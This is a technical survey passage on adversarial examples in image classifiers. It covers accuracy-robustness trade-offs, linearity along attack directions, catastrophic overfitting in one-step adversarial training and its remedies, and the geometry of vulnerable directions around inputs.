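If fragile features help a network classify, making it ignore them should lower its accuracy. A small example shows how large the drop can be. Suppose each image has two values, $u$ and $v$, which average 1 and 0.1 in one class and $-1$ and $-0.1$ in the other. Within each class, the values are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of $u + 40v$, with a large weight on $v$ because $v$ is small but very consistent.

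| Classifier | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy with l-infinity budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $u + 40v$ | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| $u$ alone | 84.1% | 78.8% |

No amount of training data would remove this conflict, because the attacker can shift $v$ by 0.2, the whole difference between its averages in the two classes. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a more general model of this kind, adversarial training with an l2 budget acts as if the data were more evenly spread in all directions, which reduces the weight on faint, consistent values like $v$.

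But the conflict arises only if robust features are not enough to classify accurately. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. Classifying photographs may be more like that task. People accurately name the objects in photographs and hardly notice the perturbations, so the robust features of an image must usually be enough to identify what it shows.

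Limited data may account for part of the loss of accuracy from robust training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple model, learning a robust classifier can require far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training method. They found a similar gap on standard image datasets. If limited data is the main obstacle, training on more images would reduce the loss.

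Results from simple models may not hold on real data, though. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that with two Gaussian classes, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even if its training data are perturbed so heavily that almost every label is wrong, but nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off if superposition is the main cause, because a network that represents fewer features can do less with the same number of units. But a larger network could in principle keep the same features with less overlap, whereas no increase in size would make $v$ robust in the example above.

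*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) traces part of the trade-off to the last layer. An ordinary last layer computes each class's logit by taking the inner product of an image's features with that class's weight vector. In a ResNet-50, the angle between an image's features and the weights of its own class averages 66.8 degrees, so only about 39% of the features' length counts towards the right logit. An attacker can change the features in the same direction as the weights, so that the full length of the change counts. Wang replaced this layer with one that picks the class whose average features are nearest to the image's. Even without adversarial training, the new network stayed accurate on CIFAR-10 under small perturbations that made the ordinary one fail. However, the new layer is also less sensitive to real differences between classes, which limits its accuracy on harder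 tasks.

Training should be able to remove some of a network's fragility without reducing its accuracy, because bugs of the kind Nakkiran described carry no information about the class. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors weights where small changes barely affect the loss, protects specifically against bugs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports cases in which fragile features mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, so these features can do harm even without an attacker.

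## Whether networks behave linearly along an attack direction

If the linear explanation is right, the direction of the input gradient should barely change over the short distances that adversarial perturbations cover. An attack that keeps its initial direction should then be almost as effective as one that updates it along the way.

### Bending and turning

Suppose an attack moves an image $x$ a distance $t$ along a direction $v$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the start and $H$ for its Hessian. To second order,

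$$\mathcal{L}(x+tv) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + t\, g\cdot v + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\, v\cdot Hv, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}(x+tv) \approx g + tHv.$$

The number $v \cdot Hv$ describes how the loss bends along the ray. If it is negative, the slope falls as the image moves, and the loss peaks at

$$t^* = \frac{g\cdot v}{-\,v\cdot Hv}.$$

Beyond that length, a fixed-direction attack gets weaker.

Whether another direction would be better depends on the part of $Hv$ perpendicular to $g$, because only that part turns the gradient. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show that for small $t$ the cosine of the angle between the old and new gradients satisfies

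$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

In an l2 attack along the gradient, tilting a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ by a small angle $\theta$ towards $(Hv)_\perp$ lowers the linear term of the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2\theta^2/2$ and raises the quadratic term by $\varepsilon^2\theta\|(Hv)_\perp\|_2$. At the best angle, the net gain is $1-\cos$ times the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts, where $\cos$ is the cosine between the gradients before and after the step. If this cosine is 0.99 for a full-length step, recomputing the direction adds only about 1% of the predicted rise.

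The two-input model that defeated a fixed direction earlier shows both effects. Its lead was $1 - 2u + 2u^2 - 3uv$, and the attack started along $u$:

| Length of perturbation | Cosine of new gradient with the first | Fixed direction lowers the lead by | Best direction lowers it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.180 | 0.183 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.422 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.842 |

So the same model is nearly linear for one budget and far from linear for another.

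The loss can be nonlinear even when the logits are linear. For a linear classifier with two classes, the cross-entropy loss is curved, but its gradient has the same direction everywhere. With more classes, the gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the logits' Jacobian, and the weights depend on the predicted probabilities, so the gradient can change direction even if every logit is exactly linear. PGD's advantage over FGSM therefore doesn't prove by itself that the logits are nonlinear.

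### Counting linear pieces

The logits of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces, and they bend only where a unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to locate every bend along a line between two images:

1. The input to each first-layer ReLU unit changes at a steady rate along the line. If it goes from $q$ to $r$ and these have opposite signs, the unit switches at a fraction $q/(q-r)$ of the way.
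2. Sort these points. Between two neighbouring ones no first-layer unit switches, so the layer's output also moves in a straight line.
3. Repeat the calculation for the next layer on each of these shorter lines, and so on to the output.

This gives an exact list of the linear pieces, often within seconds for networks of more than 60,000 units. Sotoudeh and Thakur used it to compare the line from an image to a misclassified FGSM version with the line to an equally large random perturbation. The FGSM line crossed many pieces, usually more than the random line did. It would have stayed within one piece if the image and its adversarial version were both on that piece. In one set of results for ordinary networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as the random line, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. They concluded that the results falsified the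 assumption behind the linear explanation.

They ruled out the most literal form of the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which both images share a linear piece, but the argument only requires the slopes to stay similar. Suppose a line crosses 1,000 bends, each of which changes the slope by 0.1% of its starting value. For the same number of pieces, the slope typically ends up about 3% different if the changes have random signs, but it changes by 100% if they all have the same sign.

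Sotoudeh and Thakur anticipated this objection. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the pieces along the way and found an average error above 250%. This may be weak evidence about direction. If the error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the first gradient, a change in direction alone can produce at most 200%, which happens when the gradient reverses completely, so the gradients must also have grown.

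Cross-entropy can cause such growth by itself. In a two-class linear model, the loss gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, so it is 50 times as long at 50% confidence as at 99%. The error by this measure would be 4,900%, even though FGSM's direction would still be optimal. The 250% figure therefore shows that the first gradient is a poor predictor of the size of later gradients, but not how much their direction changes.

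Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the gap between the actual loss and its linear prediction for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The gap was much larger along FGSM directions than along random ones, for both an ordinary and a PGD-trained network. This supports Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that networks deviate more from linearity in adversarial directions. However, the predicted change in loss is also much larger in those directions, so the gap may not be larger relative to that change.

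### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with one-step attacks is a more practical test of linearity, because it works only while the first gradient gives a good attack direction for the whole step. Training with FGSM is attractive because it needs only one extra gradient per batch, while PGD training runs a multi-step attack. But during FGSM training, a network can suddenly lose all its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better Than Free*.

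Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 through such a collapse, around the 23rd pass through CIFAR-10. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it.

| | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
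| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was finding nearly the worst perturbations. Networks also start training with fairly high alignment. It was 0.85 in the untrained ResNet-18, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that it is at least 0.5 in wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights.

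FGSM training then allows the loss to curve, because it uses only one point per image, at the end of the ray. In the two-input model, the lead after a perturbation of length 1 along the first direction is the same as before it, so training on one-step perturbations of that length would correct nothing. Once most images are like this, FGSM produces easy examples, and training on them amounts to ordinary training on slightly altered images.

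A collapsed network can therefore fail even against a fixed-direction attack if the attacker varies the length. Teymourian and colleagues plotted FGSM accuracy against length for a network that had collapsed under training at 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, a pattern they called "epsilon overfitting". Wong and colleagues had seen a related pattern in PGD perturbations. PGD changed most pixels by close to the maximum allowed amount on a robust network, but changed more of them by intermediate amounts on a collapsed one.

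The failure doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at a perturbation size of 10/255 with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Most of its units were off on a clean image, but faint noise switched on nearly half of them, so the gradient came from a largely different set of units. If 2% of the units are on before the noise and 50% after it, including the original 2%, and all have equal output weights, the cosine between the two gradients is $\sqrt{0.02/0.5} = 0.2$. Setting this filter to zero raised the network's gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't trace the failure to particular filters in deep networks.

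Catastrophic overfitting looks instantaneous only because most researchers measure it once per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during training. Within one 100-batch interval, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and the cosine between the one-step and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Finer measurements showed that the cosine had been declining for 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Images that the network classified correctly by only a small margin tended to fail first.

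Pan also explained why training doesn't reverse the damage. He moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost 69 to 77% of its value. Because the loss is almost the same for the robust and collapsed networks, gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

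*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different account, comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation could reveal the label to the network. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM sometimes exceeds accuracy on clean images. It is also compatible with the bending account, since a network that uses the perturbation to identify the label must respond to it very nonlinearly.

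### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training often works if each attack starts from a random point within the allowed perturbation range. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.00% without the random start and 44.01% with it. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 raised this to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.00%. FGSM training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD, which reached 50.69%.

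They thought that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM always changes each value by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations with every value pushed to the limit of the budget. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this kind of variety isn't necessary.

Their own explanation is that random starts make the perturbation shorter, since some of the step only cancels the initial noise and clipping removes more. With step size $\alpha$, the root-mean-square l2 length is

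$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

At the recommended $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, the perturbation is 89% as long as FGSM's, or about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Since the quadratic term grows with the square of the length, it falls by about a fifth. At $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$, the setting at which training collapsed for Wong and colleagues, the perturbation is back to full length. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as the random-start version, at 45.35% against 45.60%, when the researchers stopped both runs before any collapse.

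Shortening the step only delays the failure of FGSM training until perturbations are larger. On CIFAR-10, random starts extended the range in which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, robust accuracy collapsed to 0.1% with random starts but was 20.6% without them. The researchers did not repeat these computationally intensive ImageNet runs, so the plain version's advantage may be due to chance.

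Teymourian and colleagues object that length can't be the full explanation. N-FGSM, a later method, adds stronger noise and does not clip the total perturbation, yet it resists collapse better than the original random start. They argue that varied lengths make it harder for a network to learn to resist only perturbations of one particular length. Both effects may help one-step training. The experiment with PGD perturbations at the limit shows only that a multi-step attack doesn't need varied lengths.

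### Keeping the gradient straight

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalises the turning directly. It adds to the training loss a multiple of

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x),\, \nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction and ignores its length. Training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the computer has to differentiate the gradients themselves. The researchers compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, testing each network with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

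| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a penalty on gradient length | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, using GradAlign to keep the gradient's direction nearly constant recovers most of the robustness that PGD training achieves. At 16/255, even two-step PGD training, which recomputes the direction once, collapsed in some runs. Adding GradAlign to it raised average robust accuracy to 29.80%.

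SORA leaves the loss function alone and changes the length of the attack. It estimates where the loss peaks along the ray from two gradients, $g$ at the start and $g'$ after a step of size $\alpha$ along $p = \operatorname{sign}(g)$. The second-order expansion gives $p\cdot g' = \|g\|_1 + \alpha\, p\cdot Hp$, and putting this into the formula for $t^*$ gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p\cdot g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

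Teymourian and colleagues fix the numerator at 0.02 and cap the result at 16/255. The step is about 10/255 if the slope along the ray falls by half, and about 5/255 if it falls to zero. The cap applies whenever the slope falls by less than about a third. SORA then gives each input value a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$. It takes $g'$ from the backward pass that updates the weights and uses the resulting estimate for the next batch, so the method adds almost no computation.

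The benefit depends heavily on the dataset. On PathMNIST, a collection of small microscope images of tissue, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. On 100 classes of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its cap for almost all of training, so the curvature estimate had little effect.

Teymourian and colleagues also tested the method on PathMNIST with parts removed. When they stopped adjusting the step length to the curvature, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. When they instead stopped randomly varying the length from one pixel to the next, it fell only to 45.35%.

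Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far, without estimating curvature during training. Combined with penalties that keep clean and perturbed logits close, it prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the resets collapsed. The resets don't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually collapse too.

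### Gradients along a multi-step attack

A straighter network is not always more robust, as a counterexample in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) shows. Durgule trained a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of clothing, using 20-step PGD with a budget of either 0.1 or 0.2. He then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images with a budget of 0.1, starting each attack from a random point, and compared the gradients at successive steps.

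| Training budget | Cosine at the first step | Accuracy at budget 0.1 | At budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network whose gradient turned more was more robust, but most of the difference appears at a budget of 0.2, which the other network was not trained for. At 0.1, where Durgule measured the cosines, the two were almost equally robust. The cosines also varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.208 and 0.300, and he tested only one small architecture on one dataset.

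A robust network may have such a low cosine because the loss is nearly flat near the images. In the formula for the cosine, the gradient's turning depends on the curvature divided by the gradient's length, so when the gradient is very short, even slight curvature can change its direction substantially. Durgule likewise suggests that training with the larger budget made the loss flatter near the images, and that the attack found a steady direction only later. He didn't report gradient lengths, which would test this explanation directly.

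### Steep slopes and straight ones

Most other evidence links adversarial training with straighter networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance when trained with PGD, and especially with DiffAI, which trains on provable bounds. This fits poorly with the original linear explanation, which blames vulnerability on too much linearity.

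Distinguishing how straight a function is from how steep it is resolves most of the puzzle. Suppose two networks have leads that are exactly linear around an image and start at 5. If the l1 norm of the lead's gradient is 400 in the first network and 40 in the second, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 lowers the leads by about 12.5 and 1.25, respectively. Only the first network misclassifies the image, even though both are linear.

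More generally, let $m$ be the lead, and let $C$ be the most that bending can take off it within an l-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, beyond the linear prediction. The classification is safe if

$$m > \varepsilon\|\nabla m\|_1 + C.$$

An ordinary network often fails because the slope term is already too large, so a single gradient step works well against it. In a collapsed network, FGSM does little damage at the perturbation length used in training, but $C$ is large and PGD can exploit the bends in the loss. Successful adversarial training must keep both terms small compared with the lead. One-step attacks can achieve this more easily when the loss is straighter, because a single step then does most of the damage that steep slopes allow.

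In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, average gradient length predicted vulnerability to small perturbations almost exactly, which supports the emphasis on steepness. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer linear pieces makes a network robust or robust training produces fewer pieces. DiffAI training probably encourages straightness directly, because its bounds become looser when a unit might switch on or off. But straightness can't be enough to make a model robust, since FGSM also fools logistic regression, which has a flat decision boundary.

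## How many vulnerable directions surround an input

If a network were vulnerable in only one direction around an image, a defender could remove the image's component along that direction before classifying it. Moving the image that way would then have no effect, so an attacker would have to use another direction. How much this defence helps depends on how much further away the decision boundary is in the other directions. Some researchers have found a handful of vulnerable directions, while others have found dozens or a whole region of errors, partly because they count different things.

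### Many orthogonal directions from one gradient

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for sets of mutually orthogonal perturbations that each fool a network on the same image. To first order, moving at right angles to the gradient doesn't change the loss, so if a set included the gradient itself, none of its other perturbations would increase the loss. They instead chose vectors that each point partly along the gradient.

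Only a limited number of orthogonal vectors can do this. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient scaled to length one, and let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be orthogonal vectors of length one. The squares of a vector's components along perpendicular axes can't add up to more than its squared length, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^k (\hat g \cdot r_i)^2 \le 1.$$

If every cosine $\hat g \cdot r_i$ is at least $\alpha$, the sum of their squares is at least $k\alpha^2$. That sum can't exceed 1, so $k \le 1/\alpha^2$. This means $k$ orthogonal directions can all have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient, but they can't all exceed it. One such set consists of $k$ axes of a coordinate system rotated so that $\hat g$ has component $1/\sqrt{k}$ along each of them and zero along the rest.

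If the boundary is flat and at distance $D$ from the input, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ reaches it when the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path to the boundary is at least $D/\varepsilon$. The largest possible set of mutually orthogonal perturbations that all reach the boundary therefore has $(\varepsilon/D)^2$ members, rounded down.

| Budget as a multiple of the boundary distance | Orthogonal directions that reach the boundary | Angle of each to the shortest path |
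|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 2 | 4 | 60° |
| 5 | 25 | 78° |
| 10 | 100 | 84° |

A flat decision boundary has only one sensitive direction, but an attacker who can use perturbations ten times as long as the shortest one that crosses the boundary can choose from 100 orthogonal perturbations that also cross it. All of them fail if the defender removes their component along the shortest path to the boundary. Finding many orthogonal adversarial directions therefore doesn't show that a network has many separate weaknesses.

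*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) adapts the construction to the l-infinity norm, using vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s that partly match the signs of the gradient. For example, if there are four input values and all their slopes are positive, the orthogonal vectors $(1,1,1,-1)$, $(1,1,-1,1)$, $(1,-1,1,1)$ and $(-1,1,1,1)$ each match three of the four signs. If the slopes are equally steep, each vector has half the effect of the full sign perturbation, which equals the limit of $1/\sqrt{4}$.

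Tramèr and colleagues tested the l2 version on MNIST with perturbations of length 5. In a small fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 successful orthogonal directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. For a convolutional network, the average was 15.18.

They also tried to find a second direction without relying on the gradient. They used a network with smooth units and estimated its loss to second order. The best perturbation under this estimate was almost parallel to the gradient, and the best one at right angles to it didn't fool the network. This suggests that the 44 directions mostly share one weakness.

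The true number of independent directions could be well below 44. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that Tramèr and colleagues clipped the perturbed images to valid pixel values, which changes the angles between perturbations. When they repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly orthogonal. Most MNIST pixels are already fully black or white, and clipping discards any change that would make a black pixel darker or a white pixel lighter. If all pixels were fully black or white and the perturbations resembled random noise, clipping would reduce a right angle between two perturbations to about 71 degrees.

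### Directions that two models share

Of the 44.28 directions for the fully connected network, 24.87 also fooled a deeper one. For the convolutional networks, only 2.24 of 15.18 transferred. Tramèr and colleagues also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by each set. For the fully connected networks, these perturbations fooled the original network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. For the convolutional networks, the figures were 80% and 63%.

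A flat boundary explains this result only in part. If we mix the orthogonal directions using only positive weights, the mixture has a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient, so it also fools the network. But if the weights can have either sign, half of the mixtures point against the gradient. A success rate of 99% therefore means either that most of the mixtures had a positive cosine with the gradient or that the boundary wasn't flat.

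Two models can share vulnerable directions even if their gradients are very different. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports cosines close to zero between the gradients of different image classifiers. If the cosine is 0.1, a perturbation along the first model's gradient affects the second model, to first order, a tenth as much as an equally long perturbation along the second model's own gradient. The first perturbation can still transfer if it is long enough.

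On MNIST, the boundaries of different models were also close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 from an image to a network's boundary along the gradient. In the same direction, a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the first's. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63, still far too small to keep a perturbation of length 5 from crossing both boundaries.

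However, models need not share any directions. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this difference, but a quadratic model can, because it can multiply the two values. Before the change, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the models. Afterwards, the linear model was still vulnerable to ordinary gradient perturbations and the quadratic model was vulnerable to changes in the two pixels, but neither kind transferred.

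### One nearest boundary after another

Paiton and colleagues used a search that doesn't spread a single weakness over many vectors. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted class, then repeatedly looked for the shortest one orthogonal to all those already found. They stopped after finding 50 directions for every image. Their optimiser kept pixel values valid throughout, so they didn't need to clip them afterwards.

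If the boundaries were flat, the search would run out much sooner. A linear model with ten classes has nine rivals to the correct class, and the nine differences between their logits and the correct one depend on at most nine directions. Once the search has used those, no perturbation orthogonal to them can change the prediction. The tenth direction is therefore a useful test. Paiton and colleagues list accuracies at several perturbation lengths, and dividing by the accuracy on clean images gives the share of the 100 images whose boundary was within each length:

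| l2 length | Ordinary ResNet-50, first direction | Tenth direction | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, first direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

With the first nine directions blocked, an attacker could still fool the ordinary network on 89% of images with a perturbation of length 0.25. Small errors in the search for those directions are unlikely to explain this. If the boundary were a single flat surface and the first perturbation were 2% longer than necessary, blocking its direction would leave part of the shortest path open, but a second perturbation using that part would have to be about five times as long.

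The distance to the boundary grew fastest over the first few directions, then more slowly. In the ordinary network, the perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while in the adversarially trained network they became noticeable around the twentieth.

To find out what lies between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the first few, and repeated this as they added more. The average distance to the boundary again grew smoothly, but in some cases the boundary was much further away between the chosen directions than along them. They also counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. In some of the ordinary network's subspaces, as few as 40% of the random directions had such a point. Some of the excluded directions may cross the boundary nearby but push an already white pixel slightly past its limit, while others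 may lead away from the boundary. The results show that errors fill a large, connected part of each subspace, though not necessarily all of it.

This is strong evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away and made it flatter, especially along the vulnerable directions. In the ordinary network, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and bent slightly away on average, as Fawzi and colleagues had found on smaller networks. Distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on whether the network was a ResNet-50 or a larger WideResNet.

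On MNIST, the search found far fewer directions, with fewer than 30 for more than 95% of images. A perturbation of length 2 along the first direction fooled an ordinary network on 98% of digits, but one along the tenth fooled it on only about 5%. Networks trained on MNIST are therefore closer to the flat picture, with only a few vulnerable directions around an input.

### Seven directions from one forward pass

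Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, found a way to compute a small set of vulnerable directions without any input gradients. Their method starts from a simple fact about ReLU layers. Suppose a layer receives the values $z = (2, -3, -4)$. The ReLU units output $(2, 0, 0)$. The same result comes from removing the component of $z$ along a single unit vector, $v = (0, -0.6, -0.8)$, which points along the negative part of $z$:

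$$\text{ReLU}(z) = z - (v \cdot z)\,v.$$

For this input, the nonlinear layer acts like a linear layer that deletes one direction. To find the corresponding pattern in the image, Johnson and Rim multiply $v$ by the transposed weight matrices of all the earlier layers, leaving out their nonlinear units. Each nonlinear layer gives one pattern. Their MNIST network has three ReLU layers, and rewriting its two pooling layers in terms of ReLU units adds four more ReLU layers, so each digit has seven patterns in a 784-dimensional space.

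The formula is exact only at the original input. If $z$ changes slightly, the real layer still sets both negative values to zero, but the formula removes only the part along the old $v$. The seven patterns are therefore an approximate guide to where the network is sensitive.

Johnson and Rim tested them by attacking the network with AutoAttack, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the l2 length of the image. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of test digits. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace reduced it only to 25.42%.

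Much of these perturbations' effect therefore came from their components in the subspace. But removing the component in a random seven-dimensional subspace, on average only 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length, still undid about one success in eleven. Some perturbations must have ended just past the boundary, as DeepFool's do. The test also modified finished perturbations without letting the attacker search the other 777 dimensions for new ones, so it doesn't show how well blocking the subspace would work as a defence.

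The individual patterns were much less effective at fooling the network than the subspace as a whole. Johnson and Rim moved digits along each pattern in both directions, by up to three times the usual perturbation limit, and fooled the network on 7.79% of them, compared with 1.88% for random vectors. The patterns depend on where the network responds strongly, not on which class is nearest, so an attacker would still have to find the right combination of them. All these tests used MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the method would work as well on larger images.

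### When a small subspace is enough

A small subspace is most useful to an attacker if it works for many images. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when this happens for a two-class model with score $f$. For a fixed subspace $V$, let $\alpha$ be the cosine between the gradient at an input and the nearest direction in $V$. If the attacker moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction, the score falls by at least

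$$\varepsilon\alpha\|\nabla f\|_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\varepsilon^2,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. As long as $\varepsilon \le \alpha\|\nabla f\|_2/L$, the second term is at most half of the first. The attack then succeeds on every input for which

$$\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2} \le \frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Perturbations within a subspace can therefore fool the model on most inputs if the subspace contains a fair share of most gradients, the gradients are large and change slowly, and most inputs are close to the decision boundary. The number of dimensions matters only because it affects $\alpha$.

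An attacker can find a suitable subspace from the gradients of many images, each scaled to length one, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with boundary normals. If this subspace captures 90% of the gradients' squared length on average, then $\alpha$ is at least 0.5 for at least 86% of images. In a convolutional network trained to separate 0s from 8s, Dohmatob and colleagues found that one direction stood out far from the rest. Moving along it fooled the network on a share of digits that grew rapidly with the budget.

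Their theorems for neural networks cover random weights and networks whose weights change little during training. They could not extend the theorems to fully trained networks, but the predicted minimum success rates held in their experiments on trained ones. Their argument also works for flat decision boundaries, unlike the curvature theorem for universal perturbations.

### Two meanings of low rank

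Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that perturbations always lie in a low-dimensional space. When the decision boundaries are flat, the shortest perturbation runs along the difference between two rows of the logit Jacobian, which has one row per class. It therefore lies in a space with at most one dimension per class, or 10 of the 3,072 input dimensions for CIFAR-10. Each step of PGD also lies in such a space, but the rows change as the image moves, so several steps together can cover more dimensions. The argument also doesn't limit how many directions can fool the network when the boundary is curved, and Paiton and colleagues found 50 around every CIFAR-10 image.

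Liu and colleagues instead measure the structure within individual perturbations. They treat each colour channel of a perturbation as a table of numbers, 224 by 224 for a typical ImageNet classifier, and compute its singular values. If a few singular values are large and the rest are small, the table is close to low rank, so a few pairs of row and column patterns can reproduce it. When they kept only the top 20% of singular values in perturbations from the Carlini-Wagner attack, the median l2 length rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

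This shows that the perturbations have a simple spatial structure, but it is weak evidence about how many directions are vulnerable. A change to a single pixel has rank one, yet the changes to different pixels are orthogonal and together span the whole input space. A 224 by 224 matrix with only 20% of its singular values still has about 36% as many free values as a full one.

Their attacks are better evidence that a restricted search can work. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on gradients from one model and used it to choose search directions for attacking another. The attacker could see only the second model's predicted labels. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, using the autoencoder reduced the median size of the perturbations found by an existing attack from 1.63 to 1.07. But the autoencoder is nonlinear, so its outputs needn't lie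 in a small linear subspace.

### Few sensitive directions and large regions of error

A network that responds to only a few directions must have large regions of error. Suppose its output depends on only seven of 784 directions. Once a perturbation has changed the predicted class, the attacker can add anything in the other 777 directions without changing the class again. With one flat boundary, only one direction matters, and the region of error is everything on the far side of the boundary.

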